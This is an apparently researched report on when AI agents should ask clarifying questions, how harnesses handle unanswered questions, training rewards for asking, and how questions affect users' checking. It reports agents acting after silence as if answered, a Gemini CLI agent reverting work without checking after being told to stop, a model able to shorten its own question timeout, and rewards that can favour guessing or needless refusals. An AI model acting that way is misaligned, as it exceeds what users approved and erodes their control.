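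Users can also reply to a question with another question. If someone asks what the recommended method means, the system explains it and returns to the same decision. If they change the subject, it leaves the decision and handles the new message. A subscription agent needs the same flexibility. If it asks the user to choose a plan and the user replies, "Would I keep my photos if I paused it?", the agent should answer and then show the original question again, rather than treat the reply as a valid or invalid choice.

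Fixed pauses are predictable, so developers can test each one and users learn when to expect them. But the workflow has no planned way to ask about a problem that appears somewhere else. If the generated code fails, for example, the system reports the failure instead of asking the user about the input that caused it. Jeon and colleagues tested the workflow on 20 problems, but measured whether the code ran and how accurate the results were, so the tests don't show whether four pauses are too many or too few.

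## What to do when no answer comes

A planned pause lets an agent wait for an answer, but the user may not be there to give one. A subscription agent may process emailed requests overnight, when no customer is looking at a screen. Or a customer may write "Cancel my subscription", close the laptop and board a plane. The earlier rule doesn't fit either case, because it compares a wrong guess with a question that takes two minutes. Here the answer might take two days, and the subscription may renew in the meantime.

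A pause can also hold up work that has nothing to do with the question. Thariq, who maintains the question tool in Claude Code, wrote in a public discussion that users had complained about questions blocking long jobs. One user replied that they had left Claude working on a project, hoping it would keep going for hours, and came back to find it had stopped early on to ask something.

### Defaults after silence

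ZeptoClaw, a small personal assistant, has a batch mode for runs without a user. If the model asks a question in this mode, the tool for asking questions immediately returns a note about "Proceeding with best judgment" to the model and sends the user nothing. The code does this before reading the question, so "What format do you want?" and "Should I delete the file?" get the same reply, although the tool is also meant for questions about risky actions.

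Agents on Pimcore, a platform for managing product data, wait five minutes for an answer by default. According to Pimcore's *Interactive Input*, the model then receives "No response from user (timed out)" as the answer and continues. If the user clicks an option later, the software hides the resulting error, so the user may think the choice counted. Pimcore also asks the user whether to continue after an agent has made 50 tool calls or worked for five minutes. If nobody answers that question in a chat, Pimcore ends the task instead of continuing, and keeps the partial results. In unattended tasks, it answers "continue" itself, up to a set budget.

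The example agent in ZenML's *Human in the loop*, a guide to a toolkit for agent workflows, drafts a summary, asks a person what to add, and publishes the result. On a developer's computer, it waits 600 seconds for an answer. If none comes, the whole run times out without publishing anything, and the developer has to start again, but the agent doesn't guess what the person would have added. On a server, the run can wait for hours without using any computing time.

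OpenClaw, another assistant, reports an unanswered question to the model as a failed tool call. The model may then try to fix the error by choosing a value itself, as it might with any missing parameter.

For a while in 2026, Claude Code answered its own questions if the user hadn't replied within 60 seconds. TimOnWeb's *make claude code wait for your answer again* criticises this limit as too short. Thariq apologised for introducing the timer without an announcement and said that it should have been optional. He hadn't meant the question tool to be a safety gate, but some users had come to rely on it as one. By early July, Anthropic had turned the timer off by default, so Claude Code again waited for an answer unless the user chose otherwise.

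Users can still turn on automatic continuation. According to Anthropic's *settings reference*, Claude Code then submits whatever options the user had selected when the time ran out. Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, warns that this may not be the choice the user intended and recommends leaving the timer off for important decisions. Claude Code is safer with some other dialogs that it sends to remote devices. If one expires, Claude Code cancels it and continues with a default that takes no action.

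| System | How long it waits | What the model receives | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeptoClaw, batch mode | It doesn't wait | A note about using its best judgement | Nothing |
| Pimcore | 5 minutes | A note that nobody responded | Buttons that no longer work |
| ZenML, local run | 10 minutes | Nothing, because the run ends | A run that has timed out |
| Claude Code, default | Indefinitely | Nothing until the user answers | The open question |

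### When silence looks like an answer

In Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, a fault led the agent to guess when its questions went unanswered. DevinBaillie (2026), in *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay*, describes eight tests in which nobody answered the agent's questions. Each time, the model eventually received a message that the user had skipped them and that it should continue with the information it had. The message arrived after between 18 minutes and more than three hours in these tests, and after 44 seconds in an earlier session. At least once, it reached the model while DevinBaillie was typing an answer.

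Cursor's staff traced the fault to idle connections. When a connection dropped, the program returned an empty result for the pending question and reported it to the model as a deliberate skip. A second user found, in *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, that selecting an option or typing half an answer didn't prevent this. The question stayed on the screen afterwards, but answers to it never reached the model. Staff later told DevinBaillie that from version 3.10 the agent keeps waiting.

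A subscription agent with the same fault could ask the right question and still cancel the wrong plan. If the customer typed "storage" and the connection dropped, the model would be told that the customer had skipped the question. It could then cancel the music plan because most customers who cancel choose that one. The provider's records would also show that the customer skipped the question, as if they had left the choice to the agent.

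The harness should therefore record whether the user answered, declined to answer or never responded, and pass this on to the model. But a model can still guess after being told that nobody responded, as Pimcore's can. To prevent that, ordinary code has to block the tools that pause or end plans until there is an answer or a default that the developers have allowed.

Mercer (2026) reports in *Codex Auto-Answers Questions* that the model in OpenAI's Codex can set a time limit on its own question, after which the program may answer for the user. The model could choose a short limit to finish sooner, so it is safer for the developers or the user to set the limit.

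### A procedure for silence

The cost rule suggests an order of steps, although it isn't an experimental result:

1. Continue with all the work that doesn't depend on the answer.
2. Prepare the dependent action, but don't carry it out.
3. If waiting becomes costly, use a default only if the user can undo it, and report it.
4. If no such default exists, stay paused or hand the task to a person.

Codex supports the first step. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how it can shrink a question to a small marker on the screen while the agent continues with other tool calls, then deliver the answer when the user sends one. In Vaughan's example, the agent asks whether part of a program has to stay compatible with older versions. If the agent keeps rewriting that part while it waits, the answer may come too late to be useful. The agent or its harness therefore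 has to identify which work depends on the answer.

For the second step, the subscription agent can look up what happens to the customer's data under each option and draft the confirmation message. Once the customer answers, the change takes only seconds.

The third step needs a deadline, and it should come from the task. A fixed limit of 60 seconds has nothing to do with when a subscription renews. Suppose the customer has answered "storage" but hasn't said whether to pause or end the plan, which renews at midnight. As in the earlier example, the agent is 90% sure that they want to end it, wrongly ending it would lose the customer 600 minutes, and wrongly pausing it would lose them 5. Suppose also that another month's charge is as bad for the customer as losing 20 minutes. Just before midnight, the expected losses are:

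- 60 minutes for ending the plan (0.1 × 600)
- 20 minutes for continuing to wait
- 4.5 minutes for pausing the plan (0.9 × 5)

The agent should pause the plan, tell the customer, and leave open the question of whether to end it. If the plan renewed in three weeks instead, the customer would lose almost nothing from the wait, so the agent should leave the plan alone for now.

This works only if pausing is reversible, so the agent has to check that the provider keeps the photos during a pause and that the customer can restart the plan at the old price. It also shouldn't assume the customer will read the report, since someone who hasn't seen the question may not see the report either. An email will probably reach an absent customer sooner than a message in a closed chat window.

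If the customer hasn't answered and the agent has no evidence of which of the three plans the customer meant, the agent has no sensible default. Pausing one at random would probably interrupt a service the customer still wants. A support employee doesn't know which plan to pause either, but can phone the customer or waive the charge.

For scheduled runs, the agent can ask in advance. When the customer sets up a monthly review of their subscriptions, the agent can ask which changes it may make on its own and what to do if it can't reach the customer.

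### Three routes out of a pause

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that an agent should pause for a specific reason and always have a next step. They call this informed abstention. The agent blocks the next tool call, names what is missing, and takes one of three routes:

- **A targeted question**, if the call lacks a required value. The agent asks only for that value and says what it will do once it has it.
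- **A bounded check**, if the agent can't confirm something about the current state, such as whether an earlier cancellation went through. It makes one limited check, then continues or passes the problem on.
- **Handover to a person**, if the first two can't settle the matter or the action needs someone's authority. The agent explains what it tried, what is missing and what the person has to decide.

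The third route fits an unanswered question, since asking has not supplied the missing parameter. The requirement to explain the situation helps here, because a support employee who receives only "task failed" would have to start again.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested whether agents stop at the right moments, but not whether these routes work. They ran seven models on 144 simulated scenarios about staff records and servers. In 120 hazardous scenarios, the agent should have stopped or raised a warning. In the other 24, the user had already approved the action. With checks built into the harness, the agents stopped or raised a warning in 87.5% to 91% of the hazardous scenarios and completed 75% to 92% of the approved ones. The score depends on the agent's response, and nobody then supplies the missing value or takes over. The results therefore don't show how often a question or a handover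 leads to a completed task, or what happens when the person doesn't reply.

The figures for approved actions also call for caution. When GPT-4o had only a written instruction to avoid guessing and confirm sensitive actions, it completed 1 of the 24 approved scenarios, compared with 22 when the harness made the checks. But the prompt used with the harness also told GPT-4o not to ask again after the user had confirmed, and that instruction alone may explain much of the difference.

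### Late, partial and contradictory answers

An agent should respond to late answers, which the faulty versions of Cursor ignored. Suppose the agent paused the storage plan at midnight and the customer writes "end it" the next morning. The question has expired, but the answer is still a clear instruction, so the agent should check the plan and then end it. If the customer instead writes "I meant news", the agent should restart the storage plan before it changes the news plan. If it can no longer do what the customer wants, it should say so and explain what it has already done.

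A partial answer fills one parameter and leaves another open. People often give such answers, as the role-players in Ask2Decide did when they rejected a plan without saying what was wrong with it. If the agent asks which subscription to change and whether to pause or end it, and the user replies only "storage", the agent should save that answer and ask only whether to pause or end the subscription.

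Contradictory answers can come from one person or several. A customer might choose "music" on their phone and "storage" on their laptop an hour later. If the agent hasn't acted yet, it can reasonably treat the later answer as a correction, although it should confirm the choice before doing anything it can't undo. If two members of a family give different answers, the later one isn't necessarily right, so the agent has to find out who is allowed to make decisions about the account.

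The agent should check the account again before it acts, as it should after any pause. If something that affects the choice has changed, such as how long the provider keeps files during a pause, the agent should ask again.

If a developer replays a run in ZenML, the software reuses the first answer as long as the agent asks the same question at the same point. This is convenient for testing, but if someone replayed a subscription run a month later, "Which plan do you want to cancel?" would get last month's answer, even if the customer now had different plans. ZenML recognises a question by its exact text, so listing the current plans in the question would make the agent ask again whenever the list changed.

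### When people can't tell what has run

After a long wait, the user also needs to know what the agent has already done. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 public incidents with the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In several, people stopped or resumed an agent and couldn't tell what state it had left behind.

One Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" when the agent began edits that nobody had requested. The agent stopped editing, then ran a command to reverse its changes without checking for unsaved work. In a Codex incident, one component made a change and another then reported an error, so the user saw a failure and a retry duplicated the work. Another Codex user restarted the program twice after a shutdown and found that the newer conversation had disappeared, leaving an old checkpoint with a "Continue" button. The user didn't press it, because it might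 have repeated actions with real effects.

Yan could check one group of reports against the source code. When people resumed an interrupted task in Codex, the screen showed an older point in the conversation, although the later work was still on disk. The program had failed to read a record containing a decimal number. OpenAI's developers merged a fix in September 2026, but it doesn't repair histories that are already stuck.

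In 30 incidents that Yan chose from 1,161 public reports, people's attempts to intervene fully contained the problem in 6, partly contained it in 8 and failed in 8. In the other 8, people didn't try or the outcome is unknown. These numbers don't show how common such failures are, because Yan chose incidents that were well documented. Yan also coded them alone. Most of the incidents began with an unwanted action or a fault rather than an unanswered question. But like the people in those incidents, a user who returns to a paused agent needs to know what is finished and what will happen next.

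Yan recommends that software separate completed actions from cancelled ones, and show what it will repeat before offering to continue. After a night without a reply, the subscription agent could write: "I paused your storage plan at 23:50, before it renewed. Your files are still there, and I haven't changed your music or news plan. Do you want me to end the storage plan, keep it paused or restart it?"

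## Training and instructing models to ask at the right moments

A harness that can wait for an answer is of little use if the model never asks. Developers can change how often a model asks by rewriting its instructions, which takes minutes, or by training it further. Further training takes far more work but can also change what the model asks about.

### Instructions to keep going and instructions to check in

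Claude Code has a question tool, and Codex and Cursor have interactive modes, but these coding agents rarely use them at the right time, according to *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). This is probably partly because the default instructions in some harnesses discourage questions.

Developers can instruct an agent to keep going, which means finishing the job, choosing a reasonable value for anything missing, and reporting its choices at the end. This suits unattended work that somebody will review, such as an overnight draft of a report on subscription spending. An instruction to check in suits a conversation where the user is present and the next action may be hard to undo. If developers use one instruction for both settings, an agent told to keep going may treat the choice between three plans as one more detail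 to settle by itself.

It is safer to write the instruction for each kind of action. For the subscription agent, it could read:

> Look up anything you can find with the tools. Before you end a plan, make sure the user has chosen that plan and wants to end it, not pause it. If either is unclear, ask. When you write a report, choose a sensible format yourself and mention your choice.

Instructions affect how often an agent asks more than whether it asks about the right thing. For example, the reminder Tao and colleagues gave their search agents changed the number of questions far more than it changed accuracy. Strict wording can also stop an agent from taking actions the user has already approved, as Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian found when they told GPT-4o to avoid guessing.

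"Ask if you are unsure" is a difficult instruction partly because it covers doubt about both the action and the request. An agent can be certain that the cancellation tool will work but unsure which plan the user means. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a prompt that has the model assess its confidence in the action and its uncertainty about the request separately. The method needs no training and works with models that developers can access only through a provider's interface. It beat existing approaches on several benchmarks.

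### A second agent that looks for gaps

A coding agent may not notice missing information in its instructions while it is writing code. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) therefore uses one agent to detect missing information and another to write the code. The paper tested this pair on a version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, with information removed from the instructions. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the OpenHands harness, the pair solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for an ordinary single agent.

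The pair scored nearly as high as agents with complete instructions. It also asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones, which an agent told to ask on every task would not do. But a second agent usually adds model calls, so some of the gain may come from extra computation rather than from splitting the work.

*CONTRA* (October 2026), a later study, reports that both plain prompting and the method by Edwards and Schuster often miss necessary questions, because both rely on the model to decide whether to ask. CONTRA's own method first collects a broad set of possible questions, then keeps only those whose answers would change how the program behaves. On the ClarifyCodeBench benchmark, where every method was allowed five questions per task, CONTRA had the best balance of precision and recall with all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also found more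 of the necessary questions than Claude Code and OpenHands did with the same model.

These results are compatible. Edwards and Schuster measured how many tasks the agents solved, and an agent can solve a task without asking every question a benchmark lists as necessary.

### Why a reward for finishing leads to guessing

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program gives each attempt a score, or reward, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Elfeki and colleagues note that current training mostly rewards models for completing tasks and giving answers people prefer. Neither reward penalises an agent for confidently solving the wrong problem.

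The training reward has to include the harm from a wrong guess, just as the cost rule does. Suppose a subscription agent earns 1 point for the right cancellation and loses 0.1 for each question. If its best guess is right 92% of the time, guessing earns 0.92 points on average and asking earns 0.9, so training will favour guessing, even if every wrong guess deletes the user's family photos. If the developers subtract 5 points for each of those deletions, the average for guessing drops to 0.52 and asking becomes the better choice.

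Removing the penalty for asking questions doesn't solve the problem either. Many training methods compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce the better ones. A model that almost never asks will often guess in every attempt, so training has no examples of asking to reinforce.

### Points for relevant questions

The HiL-Bench team gave its model points for the questions themselves. Elfeki and colleagues calculate the reward in two steps:

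1. Each question earns +0.3 if it targets one of the task's blockers, the gaps that prevent a correct solution. It earns −0.1 if it is irrelevant or repeats a question about a blocker that the agent has already resolved.
2. At the end, the agent earns the share of blockers it found, from 0 to 1.

The frequent small rewards help the model learn which questions were good. It couldn't easily learn this from Ask-F1, the benchmark's combined score for precision and recall, because that score is available only after the whole task. The penalty for repeated questions also closes a loophole in Ask-F1.

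But the reward doesn't always rank agents in the same order as Ask-F1. On a task with four blockers, four imaginary agents would score as follows:

| Questions asked | Blockers found | Reward | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 4 | 3 | 1.55 | 75% |
| 10 | 4 | 1.60 | 57% |
| 30 | 4 | −0.40 | 24% |

The third agent asks six irrelevant questions and still scores slightly higher than the second. Finding one more of the four blockers adds 0.55 points (0.3 for the question and 0.25 for coverage), while a wasted question subtracts only 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of finding a new blocker is above 0.1/0.65, or about 15%. Most users would find that threshold far too low. If the penalty were 0.5, the threshold would be about 48%.

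Elfeki and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized open model, on 120 tasks and tested it on 30 others, with separate runs for database questions and software repairs. Precision and recall both rose on the new tasks, so the model had not simply started asking about everything. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *HiL-Bench*, a summary on their company's blog, that Ask-F1, which combines the two measures, rose 28 points for database questions and 17 for software repairs. The model also solved more tasks, although the reward didn't depend on solving them.

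A model trained only on database tasks also became better at asking during software repairs, and the reverse was true, though the gains were smaller than with training on the same kind of task. Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve by itself, rather than rules specific to databases or software. The rise in precision supports this to some extent, because a model that had only learned to ask more would probably have wasted more questions. But both kinds of task use the same question tool and harness, and every task has three to five blockers, so some of the improvement across tasks may come from familiarity with the tool.

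The experiment compared the trained model with the untrained one, so it doesn't show whether this reward works better than another. Every training task also had something missing, which is a more serious limitation for practical use. An agent that asked nothing always scored zero, so the model never practised proceeding without questions when a request was complete. A developer who uses this reward should mix in complete requests, where it's best to ask nothing.

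### Points that depend on certainty

Suri and colleagues trained models on about 9,000 examples from the When2Call dataset. Some requests call for a question, others for a tool call, a refusal or a direct answer, and the model has to choose one. The ordinary reward gives 1.5 points for the right format, up to 1 for the tool and its parameters, and up to 2 for the right type of action.

The new reward multiplies this total by a factor based on the certainty calculated by SAGE-Agent, the paper's system for choosing questions. For a tool call, the factor is the certainty of the best candidate call. For a question, it is 1 minus that certainty, and for a refusal or direct answer it is 1. If there are six equally likely ways to carry out "Cancel my subscription", a tool call keeps a sixth of its points and a question keeps five sixths.

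Accuracy rose from 36.5% to 65.2% for a model with 3 billion parameters, and from 36.7% to 62.9% for one with 7 billion. The ordinary reward brought the larger model to 45.1%, so about two thirds of its gain came from the certainty multiplier. Comparing the two rewards is more informative than comparing accuracy before and after training, since almost any training on these examples would help models that start so low. Suri and colleagues ran each training setup three times and reported the best run, so the results are probably somewhat better than a typical run would give.

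When the uncertainty is moderate, the multiplier seems to allow a mistaken refusal to earn as much as a correct question. If the only doubt is between two equally likely plans, a correct question earns at most 4 points, which the multiplier halves to 2. As the paper describes the reward, a mistaken refusal in the right format also seems to earn 2 points (1.5 for the format and 0.5 for not calling a tool), because refusals have a multiplier of 1. The training worked anyway, but developers who copy the formula should check that it doesn't make their agent refuse requests it could have clarified.

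The test also ends once the model chooses an action. Nobody answers any question it asks, so the accuracy figures don't show whether the question was useful or whether the model would have made the right call after getting an answer.

### Rewarding what the answer adds

Another approach is to reward a question for what the answer tells the agent. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, a small separate model, the clarifier, reads the conversation after each of the agent's tool calls and decides whether to ask the user something. During training, the program knows the user's true goal as a written text. It measures how probable the clarifier finds that text before the question and after the answer:

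reward = average log-probability per token of the goal after the answer − the same average before the question

If the clarifier stays silent, nothing changes and the reward is 0. An unhelpful exchange can make the true goal look less likely, which makes the reward negative. During training, the average reward rose from about 0 to 0.15 after 200 steps, which means that an exchange made each token (a short piece of text) in the goal about 16% more probable.

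The researchers tested the clarifier on τ-bench, the customer service benchmark, after training it only on shop tasks. They also trained versions with other rewards. All of them assisted the same agent, Qwen3-8B:

| What training rewarded | Success, shop | Success, airline | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clarifier | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained clarifier | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Another model's rating of the question | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
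| Probability of the goal after the answer | 15.6% | 10.0% | 2.4 |
| Increase in that probability | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |

Rewarding questions that another model judged good worked as well as the information-gain reward on shop tasks, but on airline tasks it was worse than having no clarifier. The fourth row shows the effect of a small change in the formula. When the reward did not subtract the probability before the question, it credited the clarifier for goals that were already obvious, and success fell below the level without a clarifier.

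Across five agents, the success rate averaged 23.6% without a clarifier, 23.0% with an untrained one and 27.3% with the trained one, although the five results in the paper for the trained clarifier average 27.0%. The improvement is modest, and most of it comes from the airline tasks, of which there are only 50.

A clarifier also had little room to help in this test, because Qwen3-8B mostly failed for reasons other than missing information. Even when it received the user's full intentions from the start, it succeeded on only 18% of tasks, so missing information accounted for less than three percentage points of its failures. The gains were larger with stronger agents, up to 6.4 points with DeepSeek-V3.2.

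In another test, the researchers forced the clarifier to ask and varied the maximum number of questions. Average success rose from about 15% to over 21% at intermediate limits, then levelled off or declined at higher ones, most clearly on airline tasks. They suggest that extra exchanges clutter the conversation and distract the agent. Rewarding a model for asking can therefore reduce success even if users are willing to answer every question.

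Like the methods that REVOIR improved on, a reward for information gain can favour questions whose answers don't affect what the agent should do. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline. The agent should ask when the user has to arrive, not which airline they prefer.

CLEAT rewards the difference that a question makes to the result. The training program stops at some point in a conversation and runs the rest of it several times in two ways. In one set of runs the agent first asks a particular question, and in the other it continues as it likes. The user's hidden goal is the same in both:

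value of the question = average result after asking − average result after continuing

The agent may still ask its own questions in the second set, so a question has value only if it improves on what the agent would have done anyway. Suppose it's already clear from a support ticket that the user means the music plan. The agent would cancel the right plan with or without a question, so the question has no value, but a reward for success alone would give it full credit.

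A small model, the controller, learns to predict these values, and the agent learns from the same runs. Both have to keep learning because the value of a question depends on how well the agent can use the answer, which changes during training. So that the agent tries questions it would rarely ask on its own, the program picks one question with a high predicted value and, where possible, a second regardless of its predicted value. In use, the controller asks a question only if it predicts a value above zero.

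With Qwen3-4B, a small model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings across four benchmarks. Its lead over the best competing method reached 13.2 points on a travel-planning test and 6.5 points on a test of judging whether a request is complete. The agent still showed improvement when the researchers removed the controller after training, so the training itself had made it better at asking or at using answers. Continuing to update the controller gave better results than freezing it in all six settings tested.

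This is the most direct of the rewards because it measures whether asking helped. But it requires a simulated user, because the conversation has to be returned to an earlier point and rerun without the question, which isn't possible with a real customer.

### Learning with a limited number of questions

When users will answer only a few questions, an agent has to choose them well. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) studied this with image generation. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details from each, and had a language model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, could ask one question per hidden detail before writing the description for the image generator. Its reward was the share of hidden details that its description contained.

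On 78 new images, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the hidden details and the trained model recovered 78.2%. When neither could ask questions, the untrained model recovered 14.8% and the trained model 13.6%, so training had made the model better at asking questions but not at guessing.

The researchers also trained a version with simulated users who might stop answering at any time, expecting it to learn to ask the most valuable questions first. It did no better than the other version when users were impatient, recovering 65.9% of the details compared with 69.1%.

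Both versions were worse at deciding when to stop. When they could choose how many questions to ask, up to twice the number of hidden details, they asked 0.5 to 4.8 fewer on average than when the number was fixed, and recovered 7 to 13 points less. This is probably because the program always set the number of questions during training. The reward taught the model which question to ask next, but the model never practised deciding whether to ask another.

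### When the training user answers too well

All these methods rely on simulated users or on a program that checks each question against a list. If a simulated user is too helpful and reveals its whole goal in reply to "Can you tell me more?", a reward for information will favour that question, and training won't push the model towards a better one. The information-gain researchers therefore trained their model with a strict simulated user, which revealed a detail only in reply to a specific and relevant question.

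Strict users can also teach bad habits. In HiL-Bench, a question that covers two blockers gets credit for at most one. An agent trained there has a reason to ask "Which plan?" and "End it or pause it?" separately, although most customers would prefer both in one message. The program that checks questions also rejected about 9% of the valid ones in a test against human judgements, so the training occasionally penalises a good question.

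A model that has practised only with perfect answers also has no experience following up on vague ones, such as "the one I don't use".

Some evidence suggests that the training also helps when the assistant works with people. Pranav M R and colleagues had 76 participants describe a picture to the trained and the untrained assistant and answer its questions for as long as they liked. Across 456 rounds, the final description's similarity to the complete description of the picture increased about twice as much with the trained assistant (by 0.035 compared with 0.018). Participants also answered an average of 2.8 questions instead of 4.9, and a round took 440 seconds instead of 534.

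The version of the assistant that participants used had trained with simulated users who answered every question, so it was not prepared for real people, who stopped when they liked. Participants stopped earlier with the trained assistant than with the untrained one. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have said enough. The trained assistant's questions were also about 21 words longer, so some participants may have stopped because each question took more effort to answer.

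The task was easier than most real requests in one way, because participants could look at the picture the whole time and nearly always had the answer in front of them. A customer who writes "Cancel my subscription" may not have decided between pausing and ending it. The study also compared the trained assistant only with its untrained version, so a well-written instruction might have achieved part of the same gain with much less work.

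## How questions affect users' trust and attention

A clarifying question may make users feel understood or pestered, and they may then read the result more or less carefully. "Trust" is too broad a word for these effects, which include at least four different things, and a question can raise one while lowering another.

| | What it is | In the subscription example |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | What users report when someone asks whether they trust the agent | The customer rates the agent 6 out of 7 for reliability |
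| Satisfaction | Whether users liked the experience | "That was quick and easy" |
| Checking | What users do to verify the result | The customer opens the billing page to see which plan ended |
| Justified reliance | Accepting results that are right and rejecting those that are wrong | The customer accepts a correct confirmation but objects to one that names the wrong plan |

Only justified reliance depends on whether the agent is right. If two customers give their agents the same trust rating and never check them, the one whose agent makes no mistakes loses nothing by not checking, but the one whose agent often picks the wrong plan will lose money.

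People's confidence is not a good measure of their attention. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants missed 43 of 71 such defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they took was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes when they dealt with the defect and 5.8 when they missed it, although some of the extra time must have been spent fixing it.

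### An experiment with planted errors

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested how clarifying questions affect users. They recruited 180 people online. An AI assistant asked half of them questions before giving advice and gave the other half advice straight away. Each person worked through three of six everyday decisions, such as buying earbuds, renting an apartment or planning a trip to New York.

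Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with a preference that the request left open. In one part, a new smart lock had to be installed within a week, and the user could fit it themselves or pay someone to do it. The assistant asked about two of the three preferences, offering two options for each. It then gave a response of about 200 words, with one paragraph per part.

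The researchers had prepared these paragraphs in advance, so they knew which requirement, if any, each response broke. Each person saw three responses, one that met every requirement and two that each broke one. For example, a faulty paragraph about the lock followed the user's wish to fit it themselves but mentioned that a bracket would take two weeks to arrive.

Participants had the requirements on the screen next to the response, and the instructions told them to compare the two. They then accepted the response as it was, or marked the paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote what they would request.

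| Measure | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered to them (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Time spent reading the response | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
| Time spent deciding what to change | 81.0 s | 60.4 s |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
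| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

All these differences are statistically significant, though the difference in satisfaction barely is. The groups didn't differ significantly on three other items about trust in the assistant.

Participants rated the usefulness of the assistant's questions at about 8 out of 10. Those who answered questions asked for a change based on personal preference in 11% of cases, compared with 19% for those who got no questions. But they also accepted more faulty responses, mostly when the error was in a part the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of those responses and 43% of responses with an error elsewhere, which is close to the 39% accepted by people who got no questions.

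The same thing could happen with a subscription. Suppose a customer writes, "Cancel my storage plan at the end of the month." The agent asks whether they want their files as a download or on a disk, then proposes to end the plan today and send a download link. The customer sees that the agent followed their choice of a download and may not notice that the date is wrong.

Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. In ordinary conversation, people ask and answer questions to make sure they understand each other, so users may feel that a part of the task is settled once they have answered a question about it. Or users may read a paragraph less critically when they can see that it follows their own choice. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because every response that came after questions also reflected the user's answers.

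### Trust in the assistant and trust in the answer

The unchanged trust ratings seem at odds with what participants reported at the end. Those who had answered questions moderately agreed that being asked had made them trust the final response more, with an average rating of 5.3 out of 7.

Both results can be true because the trust ratings are about the assistant in general, while the later item is about its response. Someone can trust the assistant no more than before and still believe that this answer suits them, since they told it what they wanted.

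The trust ratings also differ from the later item in that they compare people who got questions with people who didn't. For the later item, people judged how the questions affected them, although they had never used the assistant without questions. The item's wording is also leading, and survey respondents tend to agree with statements put to them.

With 90 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a small rise in general trust. Zheng and colleagues mention another 2026 study by Jung and colleagues in which clarifying questions did increase trust and confidence but took more effort.

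The questions had no apparent effect on how much users said they trusted this assistant, but people spent about a third less time reading its responses. A developer who surveyed users only about trust would have missed this change.

### Whether less checking was justified

The drop in checking was partly justified. Responses after questions fitted people's preferences better, so people had less reason to look for a mismatch. But the questions didn't help the assistant meet the fixed requirements. In both groups, two thirds of the responses broke a requirement, so people who had been asked questions had just as much reason to check for these errors.

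They became readier to accept any response, but no worse at telling good ones from bad. Acceptance rose by 15 points for correct responses and by 13 for faulty ones. Whether this helps depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If accepting a faulty response is as bad as querying a correct one, the change helps as long as fewer than about 54% of responses are faulty. If it is ten times as bad, the change helps only when fewer than about 10% are. These thresholds are rough, because people might check differently if errors were rarer, and some of them had good reasons to query a correct response.

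The basic rule for when to ask doesn't include this side effect. Suppose a customer reviews each change before the agent makes it, and 5% of the proposed changes still contain another mistake after the agent has asked its question. If the question makes the customer miss an extra 13% of these mistakes, the chance of an unnoticed mistake rises by 0.65 percentage points. When a mistake takes 30 minutes to recover from, asking therefore loses the customer about 12 more seconds on average. When the mistake is deleting files, which takes 600 minutes to recover from, the average loss is 3.9 minutes, more than the question itself takes.

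Asking which plan to delete is still far better than guessing. But the harness should check the final tool call, especially the part the question was about, against everything the customer required. Zheng and colleagues recommend such extra checks but haven't tested them.

The experiment also gives a rough idea of how often people notice a mistake, which determines how well a stated assumption works. In the group without questions, people correctly described the error in 38% of the faulty responses. Using the earlier figures, if customers caught only 38% of wrong assumptions, an agent that is 80% sure would lose them 4.1 minutes on average by stating its assumption, compared with 2 minutes by asking. Customers may catch more than that, since one sentence is easier to check than a 200-word response, but a developer shouldn't count on 90% of them noticing.

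These participants were choosing a lock or an apartment for an invented situation, and people may check more carefully when their own money is at stake. The errors were also relatively easy to find. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement and only one found a factual error, so the researchers left factual errors out.

### Questions that ask people to think again

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) seems to support the opposite conclusion, because it reports that questions from an AI system lowered trust. In the study, 108 people answered 20 questions about meal planning for diabetes. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion, and then saw it with one of six kinds of support. One group of 18 got AI-written questions that prompted them to reflect on the suggestion.

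The paper is inconsistent about whether trust fell significantly among people who got reflective questions. Its text reports a significant drop, but its table lists that result under another group, who saw charts of how well they and the AI had done so far. In the table, average trust among people who got reflective questions fell from 5.67 to 5.28, which could be chance. The two groups' other results are switched in the same way, so either the text or the table must have the labels wrong.

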